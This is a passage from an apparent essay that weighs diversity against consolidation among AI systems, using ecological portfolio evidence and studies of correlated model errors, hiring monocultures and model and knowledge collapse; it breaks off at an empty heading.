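The best-known field evidence comes from the sockeye salmon of Bristol Bay, Alaska, which return from the sea to breed where they hatched. *Biocomplexity and fisheries sustainability* (Hilborn, Quinn and colleagues, 2003) describes the bay's stock as several hundred separate breeding populations. Males that breed in deep lakes grow humped backs to attract females, while those in shallow streams stay slim, because a hump above the water would make them easy prey for bears. Some young fish spend one year in fresh water before they migrate, and others spend two. Conditions that are bad for some populations can therefore be good for others.

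Schindler, Hilborn and colleagues (2010) analysed five decades of records in *Population diversity and the portfolio effect in an exploited species* and found that the bay's annual returns were 2.2 times less variable than those of a single uniform population would be. They estimated that without the diversity, managers would have to close the fishery about ten times as often. Scientific American's *Taking Stock in Diversity* gives the closure rates as once every two to three years without the diversity and once every 25 years with it. The closure estimate is less certain than the records of actual returns because it comes from a model of a uniform stock that has never existed.

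Schindler told the magazine that fish populations that are weak now can easily become the strong ones later, so managers should protect them from overfishing. The same might hold for AI paradigms, since neural networks were a weak paradigm in the 1970s and later became a strong one. That is a reason to be cautious about dropping an alternative because it performs poorly now.

This kind of insurance can shrink, as it did among Chinook salmon in the Snake River basin, in the north-western United States. More than 90% of the populations there became more synchronised with one another over about 40 years, according to *Synchronization and portfolio performance of threatened salmon* (Moore, McClure and colleagues, 2010). Over the same period, hatcheries bred more fish and the number of large dams grew, which may have made both the fish and their habitats more alike. Salmon populations in Bristol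 Bay, where the habitat is mostly undisturbed, showed no such trend. The comparison covers two species in two places, so it cannot prove that hatcheries and dams caused the change.

Griffiths and colleagues found that 87% of the variance in the Snake River's total came from its populations rising and falling together. Having many populations may still have made the total much steadier. In a portfolio of 20 equal populations, a correlation of 0.35 would produce the same figure, and the total would still have 62% less variance than a single population of the same total size. But this insurance can decline even if the number of populations stays the same, as could happen with AI providers if their models became more alike.

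Griffiths and colleagues also warn that diversification cannot reduce a risk that affects every part at once, such as a large shift in ocean conditions. Several hundred populations would not protect Bristol Bay if the Pacific became too warm for all of them.

### Does asynchrony or averaging do the work?

Ecologists disagree about why diverse ecosystems tend to be steadier. One explanation is compensation, in which some species gain when others decline, because they do well in different weather or take over the space the others leave. Another is statistical averaging, which requires only that many species fluctuate independently. A thousand coin tosses give a steadier share of heads than ten, even though no toss compensates for another.

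Blüthgen, Simons and colleagues (2016), in *Land use imperils plant and animal community stability through changes in asynchrony*, recorded 2,671 species of plants, arthropods, birds and bats at 300 German forest and grassland sites over four to six years. Communities were more stable where the populations of different species rose and fell at different times. This asynchrony explained differences in stability between sites much better than the number of species did, so a count of species could be a poor guide to stability.

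Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2022) mathematically separated averaging from compensation in *Biodiversity stabilizes plant communities through statistical-averaging effects rather than compensatory dynamics*, and applied the method to nine North American grassland sites and two long-running experiments. Where more species made a grassland steadier, averaging was the main reason. Compensation also steadied grasslands, but it was not much stronger in those with more species. In one of the experiments, plots with more species were no steadier overall.

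The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Blüthgen and colleagues asked why some sites are steadier than others, while Zhao and colleagues asked what additional species contribute. Common measures of asynchrony also mix compensation with averaging. *Understanding diversity–stability relationships* (Thibaut, Connolly and He, 2012) reports that ecologists have not agreed on how to measure asynchrony. Zhao and colleagues add that their small plots may favour averaging, because chance births and deaths have more effect when there are few plants. Compensation could be more important across a whole landscape.

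The difference between averaging and compensation matters for AI because averaging is easier to obtain. It requires only that models make unrelated errors, so two similar products from separate teams might provide some. Compensation requires a system that does well in the conditions where the main one fails. Averaging reduces the many small errors of ordinary use, but later generations will need compensation if they face one large, unforeseen change.

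The evidence is weaker for Yachi and Loreau's second effect, a higher mean. Hector and colleagues tested both effects over three years in 480 plots at eight European grassland sites, with one to 32 species per plot. Total plant growth was steadier in the more diverse plots. Mixtures also often grew more than the same species did separately, which made total growth steadier relative to its mean. But the researchers found no sign that species that performed well raised the average by taking over, as they do in the dominance case. Three years may have been too short for conditions to favour different species in turn.

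### The corn blight of 1970

In 1970 a fungal disease called southern corn leaf blight destroyed about 15% of the United States' corn crop. Most American seed companies had bred their hybrids with a trait called Texas cytoplasm, which stops a plant from producing fertile pollen. The trait let companies control pollination without paying workers to remove tassels by hand. By 1970 more than three-quarters of the country's corn had it, and a new strain of the fungus attacked plants that carried it.

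Farmers could choose among many hybrids with different names and yields, but most of the hybrids shared this weakness. Loreau (2010) argues in *Linking biodiversity and ecosystems* that biodiversity affects an ecosystem process only to the extent that species differ in traits relevant to that process. The hybrids' differences in yield did not protect them from the fungus. Likewise, an attack on a base model could affect every product built on it, even if different firms sell those products.

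The country recovered quickly because breeders still had corn with ordinary cytoplasm, which they kept partly to produce the sterile plants. Seed companies had largely returned to it within about two years. Keeping this alternative could not save the 1970 harvest, but it prevented a one-year loss from lasting. The trait had saved money every year until then, so the blight does not prove that uniform corn was a mistake from the beginning. But the companies had some warning, because researchers in the Philippines had reported in the early 1960s that corn with this cytoplasm was unusually susceptible to the disease.

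### May's result on complexity

Many ecologists once assumed that more complex ecosystems were more stable. Robert May, a physicist who had turned to ecology, challenged this in a 1972 paper, *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?* He imagined S species that would each return to their usual numbers after a disturbance if left alone. Any two of them affect each other with probability C, and the strengths of these effects are random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. May showed that a large system of this kind is almost certain to be stable if

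σ√(SC) < 1

and almost certain to be unstable if the left-hand side is above 1.

Suppose 20% of pairs interact and σ is 0.3. With 50 species, the left-hand side is 0.95, so the system settles down after a small disturbance. With 60 species, it is 1.04, so a small disturbance grows.

May's test of stability was whether every population returns to its balance, while Yachi and Loreau's was how much the total varies. Both results can hold in the same field. In Hector and colleagues' plots, total growth varied less as the number of species increased, but individual species varied more. May also assumed random interactions, which real ecosystems do not have. His result therefore refutes the idea that complexity guarantees stability, but it does not show that diverse ecosystems usually collapse.

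The result matters for AI systems that act on one another. Chatbots that people use separately hardly interact, so adding one does little to disturb the others. Programs that trade shares against each other or pass work to each other do interact, and every new kind brings untested combinations. Engineers could respond by merging kinds, but they could also keep many kinds and limit how many can affect one another and how strongly. The second approach works in the example with 60 species, where cutting the share of interacting pairs from 20% to 15% lowers the left-hand side to 0.9.

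### What carries over to AI

Several parts of the ecological models have a reasonable counterpart in AI:

| Ecology | AI | Where the comparison weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Species | A group of models that respond alike to the same conditions | Developers can copy a rival's methods, faults included, within months |
| Environment | The tasks, data, laws, prices and attackers that models face | People change it deliberately, partly in response to the models |
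| Shock | A new form of attack, a supplier's collapse, an unfamiliar kind of task | A developer can sometimes correct every copy of a model within days |
| Productivity | Useful and correct work | A harmful output may outweigh any amount of useful work |

The ability to correct every copy of a model favours consolidation. Farmers in 1970 could not change corn that was already growing, but a developer who finds a flaw in a widely used model may be able to fix it for everyone at once. That helps only if somebody finds the flaw in time and knows how to fix it. Attackers also have the most reason to study the most widely used model.

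A plant that survives a bad year spreads into the empty ground by itself, but an AI system spreads only if someone pays for computers to run it and persuades people to use it. If a provider with 80% of the market failed, the others would have to serve five times as many customers. They might be able to rent the failed provider's data centres, but not if a chip shortage or a power cut had caused the failure.

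The dominance case also needs something to select the best performer. Competition does this automatically in a meadow, but with AI, people have to recognise which system is right. A programmer can run code from two models through the same tests and keep whichever passes, so programming could benefit from the performance-enhancing effect. A patient with two conflicting diagnoses may have no quick way to tell which is correct, so diversity offers her less, although the disagreement might prompt her to see a doctor.

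When total harm is the sum of errors made by equally good AI systems, diversity makes disasters rarer without reducing average harm. Suppose ten hospital groups use AI to read X-rays. They miss 5% of fractures on average, whether they share one model or use ten equally good ones. But if the ten models have unrelated faults, a year in which all the hospitals miss unusually many fractures is much less likely. That helps a health service that can cope with a steady number of mistakes but not with a sudden increase. It does not lower any one patient's risk, because her hospital uses only one model.

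The benefit is greater when only one system has to survive. Suppose a city's emergency service can keep working as long as one of its AI systems does. Each year, each system has a 5% chance of failing independently, and there is a 1% chance that an event such as a widespread power cut disables them all. With one system, the service has about a 6% chance of losing its AI. A second system lowers this to 1.2%, and a third only to 1.0%. After that, a separate power supply would help more than any number of additional systems. Adding systems increases the risk where any single failure harms everyone, which is a central concern in the safety argument for consolidation.

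These calculations depend on how often AI systems fail together, which researchers can measure for current models but can only guess at for later ones. Past correlations can also mislead. Corn hybrids with Texas cytoplasm had not been especially prone to failing together in American fields until the new strain arrived.

Successors are usually in the position of the emergency service, because they need only one alternative that works when the main system fails. They may not need it immediately. As with the corn, a paradigm that a few laboratories keep in working order could be enough if people can live with the failure for some years.

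Yachi and Loreau's model also suggests which alternatives are worth keeping. Under dominance, species that do worse than another species in all conditions provide no insurance, however many of them there are. A species that does worse today can still be valuable if it would do better in other conditions. Spiking networks, for example, might become useful if electricity grew scarce, because they could run on less of it.

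## Do rival AI models fail independently of one another?

Software engineers sometimes have separate teams write the same program and then use the answer that most versions give, so that a mistake in one version doesn't affect the result. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two American universities worked separately from one specification and wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program, which Knight and Leveson ran on a million test cases. Most versions got more than 99.9% of the cases right. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently. This pattern is called correlated failure. It arose because some cases were harder than others, and different programmers tended to get the hard ones wrong.

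AI developers share much more than a specification, including training data, methods and sometimes whole models.

### A better algorithm that leaves both firms worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that using the same algorithm can be the better choice for each firm and still make the firms' decisions worse overall, even without a shock like the corn blight.

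Suppose two firms each want to hire one of three applicants. Ana is excellent and the other two are ordinary, but the firms can't tell for certain who is who. Each firm ranks the applicants. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available. A firm's own recruiters rank Ana first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. An algorithm ranks her first 66% of the time, second 20% and third 14%, but it gives every firm that uses it the same list. A firm's chances of hiring Ana are then:

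| | Rival uses recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses recruiters | 44% | 42% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 48% | 43% |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 43% chance of hiring Ana, compared with 44% if both had kept their recruiters, and the chance that either firm hires her falls from 88% to 86%. These chances fall because the second firm no longer judges the candidates separately. If the first firm passes Ana over, a second firm with its own recruiters hires her 70% of the time, while one with the same list hires her only if she came second on it, which happens in 59% of such cases.

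Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen for a broad class of ranking methods, provided the algorithm is only slightly better than the recruiters. If it ranked Ana first 80% of the time and second 10% of the time, one of the firms would hire her 90% of the time, and sharing the algorithm would be an improvement.

The loss also has a limit. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show in a more general model that the best possible result is never more than twice as good as the one firms reach by choosing for themselves. They call this close to optimal, although losing up to half the possible benefit would be serious in most markets. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) adds that a shared ranking does not mean every firm rejects the same person, because the second firm chooses from a smaller pool. Sharing an algorithm may not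 change how many people are left without jobs, but it probably changes which people are.

### Shared components in hiring

In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and colleagues tested whether systems that share components tend to fail the same people. They compared how often all the systems fail the same person with how often this would happen if their failures were independent. For example, if three lenders each wrongly reject 10% of applicants, and their errors are independent, 0.1% of applicants would be wrongly rejected by all three. In the experiments, sharing training data made outcomes more uniform. The results for sharing a foundation model were more complicated, perhaps because developers can adapt the same model in different ways.

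*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined 4.2 million real job applications to 156 employers that used the same supplier, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position compared their play with that of current employees. Among people who applied to ten positions, the models recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than chance would predict. Applicants would need to apply to 25 positions to bring the share rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions were independent.

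When the researchers ran all the applicants through all the models, every applicant got a recommendation from at least one model. The models therefore differed enough to give everyone a chance somewhere, but some people would have had to apply very widely to find it.

Part of the correlation may come from the applicants. Pymetrics stores a person's results from most of the games and reuses them for later applications, so one poor performance can count against someone many times. Some people may also suit fewer jobs. The researchers compared their data with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 applications to 108 large firms, in which the pattern of rejections closely matched what independent decisions would produce. But experimenters wrote those applications, which probably varied less than real people do.

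### How often language models give the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often language models make the same mistakes. They used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face and the other, HELM, by Stanford University. Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models got wrong. They then counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer:

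| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The agreement expected by chance is lower for Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options, while HELM's have four. Nearly every pair of models agreed more often than chance would predict. Two related models from Meta chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the software company Writer did so 99.9% of the time, although no public statement connects them, so a customer who bought both for variety would have gained almost nothing.

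On Hugging Face, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs, and models with the same base architecture did so about 8 points more often. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two models of average accuracy.

These figures do not show why more accurate models make more similar mistakes. One possibility is that weak models make scattered errors on easy questions, while strong models fail mostly where one wrong answer is especially plausible. Some answer keys may also be wrong, so two models that both answer correctly would be counted as sharing an error. Neither explanation implies a common defect. More worryingly, strong models may have learned the same misconceptions from similar data. Kim and colleagues cite research suggesting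 that different models represent information internally in similar ways, which could help explain shared misconceptions.

Shared errors make it harder to use one model to check another. In one study, a model that graded other models' answers marked wrong answers as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. It therefore overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company.

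The study also simulated hiring with real résumés. Each firm picked a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had chosen independently, the rate would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. The 20 firms gave applicants about as many separate chances as five or six independent ones would have, since 0.75 to the power of 5.6 is about 0.20. Some rejected applicants were presumably unsuitable, so a rate of 0.3% would not have been ideal either.

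In a second simulation, where each firm could hire only one person, firms hired the best applicants most reliably when each used a recent model. Recent models made more similar mistakes than randomly chosen ones, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity. Of the arrangements with language models, firms did worst when they all used the same one. But the applicants who were hired under that arrangement got the jobs they liked best, because a strong applicant received several offers and could choose.

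### Forecasts

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The questions came from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three behave like "a single oracle with noise".

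This correlation is much weaker evidence than it looks. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Every forecaster's error on a question contains the same outcome, so even unrelated forecasters will have correlated errors. If half the events happened, the errors of two people who picked probabilities uniformly at random between 0 and 1 would have a correlation of 0.75.

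A better test is whether combining the models helps. The three models had Brier scores (the average squared error of their forecasts, so lower is better) of 0.183, 0.161 and 0.182. Averaging their forecasts would have scored about 0.150, as calculated from these scores, the correlations and each model's average error. That is slightly better than the best model alone but much worse than the 0.084 of Metaculus's human forecasters. All three models also overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points, and averaging cannot remove a shared bias.

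Unlike the human forecasters, the models could not look up news, which may explain much of the gap. Some of the outcomes may also have been in their training data, but the correlation hardly changed when Spiro removed the questions where this seemed likely.

### Product recommendations

Models differ more when they recommend products. In *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's and Anthropic's models 215 shopping prompts and let them search the web. They measured overlap by dividing the number of brands both models recommended by the number at least one recommended. The average was 0.35, and two lists of ten brands with five in common would score 0.33. Two runs of the same model scored only 0.50 to 0.61, so part of the difference between models was random variation within each one.

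The study, written by employees of Unusual mainly for marketers, also reports that the two providers failed in the same way in 95.1% of the 7,763 cases where neither recommended a relevant brand. The researchers classified each failure by whether the provider had never come across the brand, had found it but not mentioned it, or had mentioned it without recommending it. In most cases neither provider had come across the brand, so chance alone would produce a match rate of 93.0%. Where at least one had come across it, they matched only 14.9% of the time.

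The two providers failed at the same stage for 81% of category leaders but 99.6% of small regional brands. A shopper who consults both will get more variety among well-known products but will rarely discover a small firm that the first provider missed.

### How the baseline changes the answer

All these comparisons need a baseline, an estimate of how often independent models would agree. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows that measured similarity can almost disappear when the baseline changes. The criticism is notable because Garg co-wrote the study of correlated errors and Raghavan helped develop the hiring model.

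The main problem in measuring whether models fail independently is that some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard, and two models each get 95% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones right. Each is wrong on 25% of the test, so a simple baseline that multiplies their error rates predicts that both will be wrong on 0.25², or 6.25%. But if only difficulty links their mistakes, both will be wrong on (0.05² + 0.45²) ÷ 2, or 10.25%. Someone using the simple baseline would count the difference as evidence that the models are similar.

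Jo and colleagues took difficulty into account with a method that psychologists use to design exams. It gives a model of ability θ the following chance of getting an item right:

Φ(aθ + d).

Here d measures how easy the item is, a measures how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the result into a probability. The researchers treated each possible answer as a separate item, so the method could also account for especially tempting wrong answers. They then subtracted the predicted probabilities from the actual results and checked whether the models' remaining errors were correlated.

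Accounting for difficulty removed most of the correlation on the same two leaderboards. For some pairs of models, the correlation went from strongly positive to slightly negative. This could mean the models were nearly independent all along.

Another explanation is that the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the method classifies those questions as hard and doesn't count the shared failures as similarity. The researchers demonstrated this by analysing only OpenAI's models, which appeared almost independent even though they probably share designs and training data. Their similarity showed up only when the researchers added other companies' models, some of which could answer questions that OpenAI's models could not. Similarity is therefore hardest to detect when all the available models are alike.

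Jo and colleagues prove that a baseline with enough hidden factors can make any pattern of shared errors look like independence. They recommend explaining the choice of baseline, trying several reasonable ones and investigating any differences in the results.

The researchers' own analysis gave different answers for the two leaderboards, Hugging Face and HELM. The Hugging Face models fell into two groups that matched their developers more closely than their subject strengths, and the researchers concluded that some real similarity remained among these models. The HELM models differed mainly in overall ability, so the data could not show whether they were independent or all alike.

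The cause of shared failures makes little difference to someone who needs a correct answer today. In the example above, both models fail on 10.25% of the questions whether or not this counts as a monoculture. The cause matters more for later generations, because keeping more systems will not help with questions that are hard for any possible system, but a different paradigm might answer those that are hard only for models trained as today's are. Test results from today's models cannot distinguish these two cases. Questions that human experts find easy but every model gets wrong would be a better guide.

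### Where the similarity comes from

The most obvious cause of similarity is shared data, since the leading developers all train on large parts of the public web. Most also use the transformer architecture. After the main training, they typically refine their models using people's ratings of answers, which may teach different models the same habits. Spiro suggested all three causes but did not test them. Training one model on another's output, known as distillation, could also pass on mistakes, even between rival companies.

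Nobody has cleanly separated these causes. On Hugging Face, even models with different developers and base architectures chose the same wrong answer roughly 40% of the time, so sharing a developer or architecture doesn't explain most of the agreement. Shared data is a plausible reason for much of the rest, and the 2022 experiments by Bommasani and colleagues support it more clearly than the other causes.

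Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask how far developers can reduce shared errors without collecting more data, and when several models trained on one dataset can do as well as models trained on separate, independent data. If models trained on independent data are each wrong about a given case with probability q, then t models are all wrong with probability qᵗ. With q = 20% and three models, that is 0.8%.

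Whether rival models fail independently depends on why they fail. Training usually involves random choices, such as a model's starting values. If a mistake comes from an unlucky choice, training again on the same data may fix it. One class of learning methods usually produces the same model from different samples of data if the random choices stay the same. Researchers have proved that, for these methods, the chance that every model is wrong falls exponentially as developers repeat the training.

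Training more models on the same data does not help if the data lack the necessary information. Suppose one in every 1,000 job applicants belongs to a small group of qualified people with unusual careers. A sample of 1,000 past applicants has a 37% chance of including none of them. Every model trained on that sample could then reject the whole group, because nothing in the data shows that its members are qualified. With 5,000 past applicants, the chance of missing the group falls to 0.7%.

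Cohen and colleagues prove their limit for simple yes-or-no decisions in a worst case, so it can't be used to predict how large language models will behave. But it suggests that a new provider protects more against shared failures if it collects information that others lack. A tenth company that trains on the same web pages may correct some of its rivals' random mistakes, but it will probably have the same gaps in its knowledge.

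### How much insurance several providers supply

Having several providers protects users well against trouble at one company, as in Cursor's dispute with OpenAI, but less well if those providers all depend on the same chips or data centres.

A second provider gives some protection against wrong answers, but it is limited. When two models on HELM were both wrong, their answers differed about 40% of the time, which would alert a user who compared them. If wrong answers were random, they would have differed 67% of the time. A second model also helps when only one of the two is wrong, as long as the user can find out which. *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, a 2025 test of 50 language models on six prediction tasks, found similarity between the models, but it was rare for all of them to reject the same person and leave that person without options.

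These measurements are somewhat out of date, since none covers the leading models of late 2026. If more accurate models do make more similar mistakes, the mistakes of those newer models may be more alike than those of the models tested, but better baselines could also remove much of that trend.

Having several providers protects least against a weakness in the paradigm they share. Almost all the language models in these studies are transformers, so the results measure differences among transformers and show very little about how differently another kind of system would fail. Ordinary exam questions also cannot show how models would respond to a new kind of attack.

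Better evidence would be fairly easy to collect. Kim and colleagues point out that leaderboards already record each model's answers, so their operators could track shared errors continuously. Operators could also use these records to identify older or weaker models that are worth keeping because they correctly answer questions the leading models get wrong.

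## Does reliance on a few models narrow the knowledge that is passed on?

If every AI model gives the same wrong answer to a question, later generations may still get the right one from books or from people who know it. The mistake is more likely to last if people stop using those sources, or if developers train new models mainly on the output of older ones.

### The feedback loop

The first chatbots learned mostly from text that people had written. Models tend to favour common answers over rare ones, and people now use them to write articles, essays and web pages. Developers collect those pages to train new models, so rare ideas appear less often in the new training data than in the old. People who learn from the new models also come across those ideas less often and mention them less in their own writing.

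Rare ideas can disappear even if nothing favours common ones. Suppose two texts in a collection of 100 mention an idea, and the next collection is made of 100 copies, each of a text picked at random from the first. There is a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) that the next collection doesn't mention the idea at all, and about a 70% chance that the idea will be gone within ten rounds, leaving nothing to copy. A bias towards common answers speeds this up. If it reduces the idea's expected share by 10% each round, that share will be 35% (0.9¹⁰) of its original level after ten rounds.

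Independent human writing can stop the decline, and the more of it is added each round, the less is lost. If people write a tenth of each round's texts and still mention the idea at the original rate, its expected share levels off at about 53% of the original. If they write half the texts, it levels off at 91%.

The loop can also run without retraining, because many chatbots search the web before they answer. *RAG Collapse* (2026) simulates what happens when the pages a model finds contain its own earlier answers. It also describes a writer who asks ChatGPT for a list of the best films ever made, then writes an article based on the answer himself. An AI-text detector would not flag his article, though its substance came from the model. Writers could already copy one another by relying on Google's top results, but AI makes such articles much easier to produce.

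### Model collapse

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" in 2023 for the loss of quality and variety in models that train on the output of earlier models, and published their results in *Nature* in 2024. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) summarises the two stages they described. In early collapse, rare content disappears because each model learns from a limited sample and reproduces it imperfectly. In late collapse, the output has little variety and no longer resembles the original data. In one example, a small language model continued a passage about medieval church towers with more text about architecture. After nine rounds of training on the previous model's output, the continuation had become a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

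Model collapse is most severe in experiments where each model's output replaces the human text. On the real web, AI-written text accumulates alongside human text, which slows the collapse, as Hodel and West (2025) note in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*. Studies disagree about how much this helps. Peterson cites one in which adding real data could preserve the original range, and another in which a small amount of synthetic data damaged an image model, which then struggled to recover even when trained on real images. Model collapse is therefore a real risk of careless training, but these experiments do not show that it will happen to developers who keep and select human text.

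### Dividing the data among several models

Hodel and West tested whether several models resist collapse better than one. They randomly divided 0.8 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. They trained each copy on its share, then had it write continuations of passages from that share. They pooled and shuffled all the output, divided it among the copies again, and repeated this for ten rounds. The total amount of data was the same however many models there were, so a single model trained on all 0.8 million tokens, while each of 16 models had only 50,000.

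They measured how badly each model predicted human-written text it had not trained on, using a score called perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens each time.

In the first round, when all the models were learning from human text, the single model did best. Its perplexity then rose rapidly, as did that of the pair. The group of 16 started badly because each model had so little data, but it improved over time. Averaged over all ten rounds, the group of four had the lowest perplexity. This was true of both kinds of model tested, OPT-125m and GPT-2, although the effect was stronger for OPT-125m.

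The best number of models rose with the number of rounds, so four is not ideal in general. With OPT-125m, the single model would have had the best average if the experiment had ended before the fourth round, and the best number was still rising when Hodel and West extended the experiment to 20 rounds. As with the investments Zeppini and van den Bergh studied, a longer time horizon favours more division.

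The researchers' explanation is that a model trained on less data learns less, but several models that specialise in different parts of the data can together represent more of it. Two identical models, each trained on all the data, collapsed much as one did. Pairing OPT-125m with GPT-2 worked better than pairing either with a copy of itself. The benefit therefore came more from differences between the models than from their number.

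Larger models and more data made the collapse worse in groups of one or two models, which increased the benefit of adding models. Replacing 10% of the generated text with human text in each round slowed the decline, but using several models had a larger effect. Dividing the data did not entirely prevent collapse. The models were thousands of times smaller than today's leading ones. Perplexity is an average over ordinary text, so a model could score well on it and still lose a rare idea.

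The experiment also suggests that companies have little reason to divide their data. A developer that trained on only a quarter of the available text would have a worse model now, while the benefit would come several generations later and go partly to its rivals.

### Knowledge collapse

Peterson defines "knowledge collapse", a similar process among people, as the progressive narrowing of the information available to them, along with what they think is available and useful. Unlike models, people can choose their sources, so he built a simulation to find out when they would choose well enough to prevent this narrowing.

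The simulation represents knowledge as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones at the edges. In each round, 25 people choose whether to draw a sample from the whole curve, draw one from a cheaper AI source, or learn nothing. By default, the AI source covers only ideas within 0.75 standard deviations of the average, a little over half of the curve. The latest 100 samples make up public knowledge. People earn more when their sample brings public knowledge closer to the whole curve, and they gradually learn which source earns them more. Every ten rounds, a new generation arrives and assumes that public knowledge covers everything.

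Peterson measured the gap between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). After nine generations, the gap was 0.09 if the AI source cost as much as the full source, 0.22 if it was 20% cheaper and 0.40 if it was half the price. He describes the last gap as 3.2 times the first, but 0.40 is about 4.4 times 0.09.

Without new generations, public knowledge lost its rarest parts and then stabilized. It kept narrowing only when new generations mistook what they inherited for the full range of knowledge. People prevented much of the narrowing if they quickly noticed that rare knowledge was more valuable, and there was almost no narrowing if the AI source covered two standard deviations instead of 0.75.

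Peterson invented the prices and learning speeds, and calls the curve a metaphor. His most questionable assumption is that AI makes only common knowledge cheaper, since a system that could search an archive for forgotten work would make rare knowledge cheaper too. He does have some evidence that models' answers overrepresent the familiar. When he repeatedly asked two models from 2023 to list languages, they named Italian 508 times and a sign language only once, though slightly more people use sign languages than speak Italian.

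People can also check a model's answers. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes Collins and colleagues' simulation of Rogers' paradox, the idea that easy copying may not make a population better off, because copiers rely on others to keep learning directly from the world. The paradox persisted when people could also copy an AI system that followed the population's average, but it disappeared when people whose copying failed could override the AI and learn for themselves. This suggests that the ability to check an answer may protect knowledge even if everyone uses the same model.

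People might lose that ability if they had less reason to learn. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, study how AI, particularly AI that acts on its own, changes people's incentives to learn and what a society knows in the long run. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) assesses a model of this kind, in which AI replaces human effort but not the shared knowledge that effort would have produced. It considers the risk real, but objects that the result depends on how much people would reduce their effort, which nobody had measured for the model. The model also assumes that AI cannot create general knowledge, which is becoming harder to defend.

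### Writing with AI help

Experiments on writing have found that AI help can make people's work more alike. In a 2024 study, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories and let some of them get ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with these ideas as more creative on average, especially those by less creative writers, but these stories were also more similar to one another than the stories written without AI help.

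The effect depends on the model. Vishakh Padmakumar and He He found that essays became more alike when people wrote them with InstructGPT, a model refined using human feedback, but not significantly more alike with the original GPT-3. The similarity came mainly from InstructGPT's contributions, and the passages people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before. Both experiments were short, so they can't show whether years of such help would change how people write on their own.

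### The range of scientific research

Scientists who use AI also seem to benefit individually while studying a narrower range of topics as a group. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025, and used a language model to identify the 310,957 that used AI. Scientists who adopted AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations.

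To measure the range of topics, the researchers represented each paper as a point, with papers on similar topics close together, and measured how wide a region random batches of papers covered. The region was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers. It was smaller in all six sciences and in more than 70% of the over 200 subfields. This seemed to be mainly because scientists used AI more on topics with plenty of data. Papers that cited the same AI study also cited one another 22% less often, which may lead scientists to repeat work without noticing.

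These results do not show that science as a whole has narrowed. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, and adding papers on a smaller range of topics does not remove other topics. Science would narrow only if AI research displaced other work, for example by drawing away its funding. Most of the data also concern older techniques, and the results for generative AI are preliminary. Hao and colleagues accept that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

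Some newer evidence is more encouraging. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that research using AI tended to be more novel and to receive more citations. Individual results can be more novel even while research as a whole covers a narrower range of topics. If 100 laboratories each use AI to study a different protein, every result may be new, though all are about proteins. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that in some settings AI directs researchers towards less explored areas. It also describes models by Joshua Gans in which moderately capable AI encourages work on familiar problems, while highly capable AI encourages more novel research. If he is right, better AI could reverse the narrowing.

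Publishing more studies does not help much if they have the same errors. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) presents a model in which AI increases the number of studies but also makes their errors more alike and leads scientists to suppress more null results. A mixture of human and AI research does best in this model. By the portfolio formula from ecology, averaging ten studies with independent errors reduces the variance of the error to 10% of a single study's, while averaging 30 studies whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 reduces it only to 23%. The 30 studies are better than the ten only if the correlation is below about 0.07.

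### What archives can preserve

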